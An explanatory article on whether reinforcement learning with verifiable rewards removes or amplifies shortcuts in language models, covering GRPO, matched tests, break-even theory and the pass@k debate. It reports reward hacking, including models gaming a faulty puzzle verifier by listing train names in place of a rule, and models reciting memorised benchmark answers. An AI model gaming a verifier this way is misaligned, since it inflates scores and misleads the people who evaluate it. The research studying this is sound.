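# Whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes or amplifies pretrained shortcuts

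## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what is a shortcut?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to improve a language model by giving it problems that a computer program can grade. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. The problems are usually in mathematics or programming, because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests.

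The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Chat assistants had mostly learned from human feedback through a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for an answer it verifies as correct and nothing otherwise. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that a model trained with this method, with no stage of imitating worked solutions, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

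DeepSeek's accuracy reward depended only on the final answer and put no constraint on the reasoning before it. That freedom is much of the method's appeal, but it also means a model earns the same reward whether it works out the correct answer or reaches it by a shortcut, such as remembering it, guessing, or exploiting a quirk of the problem or the checking program. A rising score therefore doesn't show whether training made the model drop such shortcuts or rely on them more. Most controlled experiments on this use open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights), and their findings may not hold for the largest commercial models.

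### What the model brings to training

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Pretraining sets the model's weights by having it predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the process in unusual detail, because they released all of their data. They pretrained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the kinds of sources other open models use, plus a large new collection of academic PDFs. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A last stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the models to handle long documents.

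Pretraining produces a base model. Studies of RLVR use the term a little loosely, for whatever model the reinforcement learning starts from. This is usually the model straight after pretraining, but developers often add other stages in between. Olmo 3 Think, for instance, was trained to imitate worked examples and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers before RLVR.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the model already tends to lay out solutions in certain ways and put the answer in certain places, and it may have seen some of the test problems. The Olmo mid-training mixture deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Ettinger and colleagues object that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose developers have not released their pretraining and mid-training data, so outsiders cannot tell what reinforcement learning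 added. They therefore trained a set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model, using problems they had screened against the pretraining and mid-training data.

### One training step

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop that begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts. The model picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts in a group differ, and usually some are right and some are wrong.

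The verifier then scores each rollout. For mathematics, it typically looks for the final answer in an agreed place, often inside a typeset box, and compares it with the answer key. For code, it runs the program on test cases. The training software turns these scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group. The weight update makes tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. A cap called clipping limits how much one update can change any token's probability. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts, and the process repeats.

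DeepSeek trained its model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, so it graded more than five million responses. It rewarded the model for accuracy and, with equal weight, for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Fixed rules make reward hacking harder but do not rule it out, as an example with toy trains will show.

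### The advantage, worked through

The algorithm in DeepSeek's run, and in most of the research on this question, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For rollout *i* with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the same group.

Take a group of 8 rollouts, 6 of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.75. With right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write as √(k(G − k))/G for k correct rollouts out of G. Here that is √12/8, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.732. The six small pushes up and the two large pushes down add to zero. (Software that uses the sample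 standard deviation, with G − 1 in the denominator, gets +0.540 and −1.620.)

Suppose that three of the six correct rollouts derive the answer, two repeat it from memory and one guesses. All six get +0.577, because the formula doesn't include how a rollout reached its answer. Suppose also that one of the two wrong rollouts reasons correctly until a mistake in its last line. Every token in it gets −1.732, including those in the correct steps, because GRPO gives each token the advantage of the whole response, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

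Bay and Yearick prove that, for one prompt at an unclipped step, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a difference: the average direction that would make the correct rollouts more likely, minus the average direction that would make the wrong ones more likely. The update therefore favours whatever distinguishes the correct rollouts from the wrong ones, whether that is sound algebra or a memorised answer. It is strongest when the group splits evenly and zero when the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, so a problem that the model gets right eight times out of eight produces no update, however the model reached its answers. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that produce no update at 44%.

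### Shortcuts

The idea of a shortcut is older than RLVR. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows well only when they stand on grass. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when they broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to classify by position.

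The network's success on the new pictures matters as much as its later failure, because it shows how an ordinary test can miss a shortcut. Test items from the same source as the training items have the same accidental regularities, so they can't distinguish a shortcut from the solution the designers intended. Distinguishing the two requires changing the accidental feature.

In RLVR, a shortcut is a way of getting the reward that skips work the task is meant to require and that fails when an incidental feature of the problem changes. Both conditions are necessary, because a method that skips steps but still works on altered problems is simply efficient, while failing on those problems despite doing all the intended work reflects limited skill. Applying the definition takes some judgement, since someone has to decide what the task requires and which features are incidental.

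Four kinds of shortcut matter most for RLVR. The most obvious is recalling leaked answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B the opening words of a problem from the MATH-500 benchmark, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, made up a different question and answered that instead.

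Learned answer format is a subtler case. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows a base model that ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and an RLVR-trained version that puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a scoring program that reads only boxes gives credit only to the RLVR-trained model. Format fits the definition less clearly than the other kinds of shortcut, because boxing a correct answer is legitimate. It counts as a shortcut because the score rises without any change in the answers, and the gain disappears once the scoring program also reads answers in plain text.

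Other shortcuts are heuristics that rely on surface features of a task, much as an image classifier might recognize a cow by the grass behind it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created one by numbering each training problem with its own answer, so a model could answer correctly by copying the question number.

The last kind of shortcut is an output that satisfies a faulty verifier. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required a general rule explaining why some toy trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A verifier accepted these lists, which contain no rule, because it checked only whether each train got the correct label.

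A habit that a model had before RLVR is not necessarily a shortcut, even if RLVR makes it more frequent. It is a shortcut only if it gives wrong answers when the problem changes. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers mathematics problems by writing Python code and then predicting its output without running it. The evidence on whether this method still works when the problem changes is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which suggests it wasn't just recalling answers. When they retold the problems as a different story, it stopped writing code. The habit therefore seems to depend on familiar wording, but this doesn't show that it gives wrong answers.

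### Measuring "remove", "amplify" and "create"

To say that training removed a shortcut is to compare two models, the base model and the trained one, on how much each depends on the shortcut. The instrument for this is a matched test, which scores the same items with and without the feature that the shortcut needs. Reliance is the difference:

reliance = score with the feature − score without it

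When a model already relies on a shortcut, training removes the shortcut if reliance falls to about zero and amplifies it if reliance grows. Training creates a shortcut if reliance starts near zero and ends well above zero. The invented figures below show why we can't tell from benchmark accuracy which of these happened. In every row, the benchmark contains the feature and benchmark accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

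| Effect of training | Base model, with / without the feature | Trained model, with / without the feature | Reliance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut removed | 50 / 30 | 80 / 80 | 20 → 0 |
| Shortcut unchanged | 50 / 30 | 80 / 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Shortcut amplified | 50 / 30 | 80 / 30 | 20 → 50 |
| Shortcut created | 50 / 50 | 80 / 50 | 0 → 30 |

The measured gain from RLVR can depend on which answers the grading program accepts. On 500 multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, Lyu measured a gain of 30.6 points in accuracy when the program counted only boxed answers. The gain was 9.8 points on the same responses when the program also accepted answers stated outside a box.

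Matched tests change different things for different shortcuts. To test for answer format, researchers change the scoring program, as in Lyu's comparison. To test for a planted cue, they change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues count a response as shortcut reasoning if the model answers correctly with the cue and incorrectly without it. To test for exploitation of a faulty verifier, researchers can check the same response again under different conditions. Helff and colleagues rename every train in the puzzle but keep the colours and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list that mentions "train0" fails. Their method needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

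Single responses prove little in a matched test, because a model that solves a problem half the time will by chance pass with the cue and fail without it in a quarter of all pairs. Matched tests should therefore compare pass rates over many items. They also measure whether a model depends on a feature rather than whether the model uses it. A model might copy the answer from the question number when the number is there and work the problem out when it is missing, and its measured reliance would be zero. A cue that points to a wrong answer would expose the copying, and Zhang and colleagues tried misleading cues as well as missing ones. Whether reliance appears to fall can also depend on the scale. In the "unchanged" row of the table, reliance stays at 20 points but falls from 40% to 25% of the model's score with the feature, so a researcher who reports shares could fairly call that a reduction.

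Recall is the hardest of the four to match because researchers can't remove a leaked problem from a trained model. They have to use new problems and hope these are equally difficult, or shorten a question, as Wu and colleagues did, until it no longer contains enough information to solve.

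## When does rewarding correct answers favour a shortcut?

RLVR can make a model use a shortcut more or less often, and a simple theory predicts which. On this theory, a model already has several ways of approaching a problem before RLVR begins, and training mainly changes how often it uses each one. The approach that gets the most correct answers on the training problems comes to dominate. A shortcut therefore spreads if it is right more often than the model's reasoning on those problems, even if that reasoning would be more accurate on others.

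### Selection among reasoning patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea by sorting responses into reasoning patterns, or recognisable ways of approaching a task. In their Countdown task, a model adds and subtracts listed numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 7, to reach a target, such as 9. One pattern starts with the largest numbers and adjusts with the smaller ones, while another looks for a pair that gives the target directly. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this task for 5,000 steps, then compared 64 responses to each of 256 questions with the same model's responses before this training.

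Higher accuracy could mean that the model chose better patterns or that it carried out the same patterns more skilfully. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave each model the opening of a response by the base model, long enough to fix the pattern, and let it finish. Across their tasks, the patterns with higher success rates became more frequent. Accuracy within a pattern barely changed in Countdown, but across all the tasks they claim only that it "sometimes" stayed the same. They also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was built on, and found that QwQ mostly used the patterns that had worked best for Qwen. That comparison used only one question from each of four tasks. They also could not measure accuracy within QwQ's patterns, so they did not test whether that accuracy stays the same at 32 billion parameters.

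A later version of the work, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, traces the shift to a small set of critical tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similarly sparse changes under three algorithms, including GRPO and the older method that Chen and colleagues used, so the pattern does not seem specific to one algorithm.

A weakness of these experiments is that another language model drew up most of the categories. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define a strategy as a group of rollouts that training reinforces or suppresses together, regardless of content. When they tested this definition on correct MATH-500 solutions, those using the same method strongly reinforced one another, while those using different methods had weak or negative effects on each other. Recognisable methods therefore seem to be a fair approximation of what training selects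 among, although a language model labelled the methods here too.

Chen and colleagues' mathematical account rests on two assumptions. The model first picks a pattern and then produces an answer, and each pattern's success rate stays constant throughout training. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The best possible policy under that objective uses pattern *i* with probability

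π_new(i) = π_start(i) · exp(p_i / β) / Z

where p_i is the pattern's success rate and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value of β. At that value, an advantage of a single percentage point in success multiplies a pattern's odds against its rival by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The starting frequencies then hardly affect which pattern wins in the end.

The patterns' starting frequencies affect how long the best one takes to become dominant. If the model's overall accuracy at the start exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one, the best pattern grows steadily. If a second pattern's success rate also exceeds the overall accuracy, both grow, and the more common one can slow the other's growth. In one of the paper's examples, the best pattern starts at 5% of responses and its main rival at 70%. In such cases, the time the best pattern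 needs can grow faster than exponentially as its starting share shrinks, so a training run may well end before it takes over.

### The break-even point

The simplified model below has two strategies, a shortcut and reasoning. It assumes that every rollout uses one or the other, that their success rates p_s and p_r stay fixed, and that the language model has the same probability of using the shortcut on every problem.

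Let x be the share of rollouts that use the shortcut. One training step multiplies the use of each strategy by exp(η × its success rate), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The odds of using the shortcut become

x_new / (1 − x_new) = x / (1 − x) · exp(η(p_s − p_r))

Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of the shortcut change by η(p_s − p_r) per step. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that this formula is exact for the natural policy gradient, an idealised training rule that measures step size by how much the output probabilities change.

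GRPO follows the rule only roughly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out its dynamics for good and bad answers under an unreliable verifier, and the same algebra applies to two strategies. GRPO divides the gap in success by the standard deviation of the rewards, while the ordinary gradient multiplies it by x(1 − x), where x is one strategy's share, which slows the change once either strategy dominates. Both factors are positive, so the direction of change still depends only on which strategy succeeds more often.

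Suppose the shortcut starts at 80% of rollouts and succeeds 70% of the time, while reasoning succeeds 50% of the time. The gap is 0.2 in the shortcut's favour. With η at 0.1, the shortcut's log-odds rise by 0.02 per step, and after 100 steps it accounts for 96.7% of rollouts. Accuracy on the training problems rises from 66% to 69%, even though reasoning falls from 20% of rollouts to 3.3%.

Now suppose the shortcut always fails on a share q of the training problems and still succeeds 70% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 0.7(1 − q), which equals the 0.5 rate for reasoning when q is 2/7, or about 29%.

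| Problems on which the shortcut always fails | Shortcut's average success | Shortcut use after 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 96.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 56% | 87.9% | 98.8% |
| 28.6% | 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 42% | 64.2% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 28% | 30.7% | under 0.1% |

In the second row, perhaps the most troubling, training entrenches the shortcut even though one training problem in five defeats it completely. In general, the share of problems that must defeat the shortcut for training to break even is 1 − p_r/p_s, so it also depends on how well the model reasons. That share would be 7% if reasoning succeeded 65% of the time, and 50% if it succeeded 35% of the time.

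An exact tie leaves the shares unchanged in this model, but that may not hold in practice. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a model with several correct ways of answering and some incorrect ones, and shows that the most common correct way at the start takes over when all the correct ways are equally rewarded. A shortcut that starts out more common could therefore take over in a tie, so the real tipping point in the example is probably somewhat above 29%.

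### Two cases with proofs

Rewarding correct answers can also favour reasoning over a shortcut, and Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) prove this for one case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. The task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some pretraining examples show only the answer, and others work through the string bit by bit. After pretraining, the model's long answers are always correct, but its short answers are guesses and are correct only half the time.

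When the model then trains on its own correct answers, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by the ratio of the success rates, so the break-even point is the same. Here the odds double each round. Starting from 1%, long answers pass one third of the total in six rounds, and a model that always outputs its most likely next token then switches to long answers. In experiments with 50-bit strings and 25% long examples, accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100%. However, guessing is an easy shortcut to beat because it fails on half of all problems.

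*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives an example in which training can favour an answer that passes half the time over one that always passes. The model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1, 1" for every prompt, "2, 2" for half of the prompts, and mixed answers for none. If the model picks 1 with probability p at each position, then choosing 1 first succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. Choosing 2 first succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. If p starts below 1/3, training converges on "2, 2" and accuracy stays at 50%.

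This result shows a gap in the two-strategy model, which ignores that a language model chooses its reasoning one step at a time. A correct step earns credit only if the model usually completes the rest of the solution. A base model that often starts a sound derivation but makes a mistake later may therefore learn to avoid such derivations.

### Where the rule breaks down

The log-odds rule describes an average over unlimited rollouts, but real groups are small. If a model reasons in 1% of its rollouts, a group of 8 has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, chance of containing at least one rollout with reasoning. If reasoning works half the time, about 3.9% of groups contain a successful example. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that training can lose rare correct solutions this way, because updates from other problems change the shared weights before the rare solution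 earns any reward. The risk is greatest for a solution specific to one problem. If the same 1% strategy applies to every problem, an average of about 2.5 groups in a batch of 32 will contain it.

Longer training may also help. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, show that the expected update to an option scales with how often the model already uses it. A better but rare option therefore barely gains probability at first, but can become more likely once the common one has levelled off. Neither longer training nor a larger batch helps with an option that the model never samples.

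Even a heavily used shortcut can go uncorrected, because a group of answers with identical rewards produces no update. If a shortcut gives the right answer 95% of the time on some problems and the model always uses it there, about two thirds of groups of 8 answers are entirely correct and so produce no update.

The same thing happens, less obviously, on problems that ought to correct the shortcut because it always fails on them. The model learns from a group of rollouts on such a problem only if at least one rollout reaches the answer by reasoning. In the worked example, this happens in 57% of groups when the model uses the shortcut in 80% of rollouts, but in only 12% of groups when it uses the shortcut in 96.7%. Adding counterexamples late in training may therefore do much less to correct the shortcut than including them from the start.

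Easy problems can provide the successful reasoning that training would otherwise lack. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a small network that has to find the end of a chain of links. They prove that rewarding only the final answer teaches the network to follow the chain link by link, provided that enough training problems start near the end. As the share of these short problems approaches zero, learning long chains becomes infeasible. The best training mix for removing a shortcut would therefore include problems that are easy to solve by reasoning but on which the shortcut fails. This is harder to arrange than adding difficult problems.

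The break-even point also assumes that the model cannot distinguish problems where its shortcut works from those where it fails. Suppose the shortcut fails on 40% of problems. The single-tendency model predicts that shortcut use falls to 64% on all problems after 100 steps. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of problem instead uses the shortcut in 97% of rollouts where it works and 3% where it fails. Liu proves that in the extreme case, where every problem has its own separate policy, idealised training never lowers the success rate on any problem. Real models share weights between problems but can also respond to differences between them, so they fall somewhere between the single-tendency model and Liu's extreme case. They still have the shortcut, and may wrongly use it on new problems that merely look like the ones where it used to work.

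### What the theory predicts

The theory makes several predictions that experiments can check:

- Changing the training problems or the verifier should be enough to reverse the trend, with the same model and algorithm. Experiments with planted cues have found a threshold of this kind, and Helff and colleagues saw shortcuts grow under a weak verifier but stay near zero under one that rejected them.
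- A reward that has nothing to do with correctness gives every strategy the same success rate, so it should cause no systematic shift. If random rewards raise scores, the cause must be something the theory leaves out.
- The same training should have opposite effects on different base models if one already reasons well and the other succeeds mostly through the shortcut.
- A shortcut that almost never fails on the training problems should survive training largely intact, whatever happens to the model's accuracy.
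- If training mainly changes how often a model uses methods it already has, the base model should be able to produce most of the trained model's correct solutions, given enough attempts.

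## Could the base model already solve what the trained model solves?

The last of these predictions, which researchers call sharpening, is that training raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce and adds no new ones. Some researchers have tested this by giving both models hundreds of attempts at each problem, and others by transferring small pieces of the trained model's behaviour to the base model.

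### Counting many attempts

The standard measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is simply average accuracy. An estimate from exactly k answers per problem is noisy, so researchers usually draw a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

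This estimator is unbiased, so on average it gives the true probability of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) averages this expression over problems to explain the shape of pass@k curves. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1 but a lot to pass@256.

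The curves of two models can therefore cross. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on any given attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 128 | 72% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 92 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for a single answer, but it no longer solves 40% of the problems at all. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also interprets such crossings as a result of how training redistributes probability across problems, not as an absolute ceiling on what the base model can do.

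### The study behind the debate

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made these crossings central to a debate. They compared published RLVR models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and mathematics with pictures, using starting models that had already received some further training after pretraining. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

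The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to compare algorithms and follow a model over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

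| Model | Training problems | Test problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems. The later training seems to have taught the model those particular problems more than mathematics in general. Over the same period, pass@256 fell on all three sets.

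The early part of the run fits the paper's conclusion less well. After 150 steps, the trained model was still one point ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared were also ahead there, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Training can therefore raise accuracy a great deal before it reduces coverage, at least on a benchmark where the base model can solve almost every problem. On the test problems, however, all six algorithms left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If the base model really can solve those problems, RLVR made only a minority of its solutions reliable.

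Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. They also measured perplexity, which is lower the more probability a model assigns to a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was similar to its perplexity on its own more typical responses. The perplexity test covered only two problems, so it is weak support for the paper's claim that every reasoning path in the trained model already exists in the base model.

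The gap at large k remained even when the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its output was as varied as the base model's, so a loss of randomness explains only part of the gap. Distillation trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its base model at every k.

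Newer models show the same convergence. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and drew 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. For Qwen3-8B at 256 attempts, the base model scored 68.3% and the trained model 66.8%. Both gaps are smaller than two problems in 120, so the base models caught up but did not clearly pull ahead. Gaps this small are a reason to test statistically whether the base model overtakes the trained one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* provides a paired test for this and notes that earlier work relied on point estimates or on separate intervals for each k.

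The total number of problems solved can also hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even if its pass@256 falls, and Zhou recommends separately reporting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model did not. The trained model in *INFUSER* (2026), however, stayed ahead of its base model on four mathematics benchmarks up to 128 attempts.

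### Does a large k reward guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.999^256) of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that works out only that the answer is below 100, and then guesses, is right on 1% of attempts and has a pass@256 of 92%. The base model in the invented example above has these same two scores, so it could outscore the trained model at large k without solving any of the problems.

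*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) reports a real case in which a base model reached a perfect pass@k after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers in total. The paper proposes replacing pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At a τ of 50%, the base model in the invented example would score zero and the trained model 60%.

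Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They found the same crossings in code, where they note that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. For mathematics, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning. Of the hard problems that remained, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

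These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole crossing. But they cover few problems, and they show only that at least one of hundreds of attempts was sound. They don't show how many of the base model's correct answers came from sound reasoning, which matters more for a study of shortcuts.

### Requiring sound reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took up that question with a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. CoT-pass@k uses the pass@k formula but replaces c with a smaller count, D, the number of responses in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

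CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − D, k) / C(n, k)

Reading so many long solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. They told it to check each solution step by step, list any missing steps and any errors of calculation, logic or concept, and finish with a yes or a no. The judge assessed every solution three times. They reported the results under a lenient rule (at least one yes), a majority rule and a strict rule (three out of three), and checked verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

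They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model scored clearly higher at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition benchmark, because the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

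In one AIME 2024 solution that the stricter measure filters out, the base model reached the correct answer, 371, through incorrect counts. The problem requires counting the red and blue colourings of an octagon's corners for which some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. For two, three and four blue corners, the model counted 20, 40 and 46 colourings, but the correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the errors cancelled out. The judge rejected the argument. The exact cancellation also suggests that the model may have remembered the answer and adjusted its counts to fit.

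The size of the trained model's lead depends on the judge. Because the instructions treat missing steps as errors, a correct but terse solution might fail, and base models tend to write shorter solutions than trained ones. Running the same judge three times removes random errors but not consistent ones. The comparison also covers only one trained model. Still, the findings conflict less with those of Yue and colleagues than they seem to. Yue and colleagues looked for one sound solution per problem and usually found it. Wen and colleagues show that a base model often reaches correct answers through unsound reasoning, and that on AIME this leaves some problems with no solution that passes the judge.

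Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does and groups of rollouts are large. This amounts to the break-even rule for soundness. They acknowledge that the assumption about success rates can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to give correct answers, and that training may then reinforce the bias.

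### Where the two models choose different words

Several groups have compared base and trained models token by token to learn how training changed the results, since counting solved problems shows only whether they changed.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* compares base and trained models token by token, using four pairs of Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The base model answers a MATH-500 problem, always writing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers record the trained model's most probable token after the same text. If the two tokens differ, the researchers check whether the trained model's token was among the base model's five most probable.

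According to the paper's abstract, 1–3% of positions were altered and the promoted token was always within the base model's top five. But in the detailed results, the models differed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, depending on the pair, and in roughly 1% to 3% of those cases the trained model's token came from outside the top five. On average, the promoted token was about the base model's second choice. The changes also fell where the base model's predictions were uncertain. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was about 8 to 13 times higher at reranked positions than at unchanged ones.

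The researchers next let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. That result is nearly true by definition, because when both models always write their top token, replacing every token that differs produces the trained model's response.

Their other interventions are more informative. Inserting a random alternative from the base model's top 20 gave no improvement, so the particular token matters. In another test, the trained model supplied the token wherever the base model's entropy passed a fixed threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair, came close for another and recovered part of the gain for the remaining two.

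This paper's strongest support for sharpening comes from a cheap training method that uses the base model's own right and wrong answers to 50 problems it sometimes solves to adjust its choices at high-entropy positions. For about $5, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two published RLVR models built on the same base reached 41.0% and 48.5%. Fifty problems can hardly teach much new mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the base model already had.

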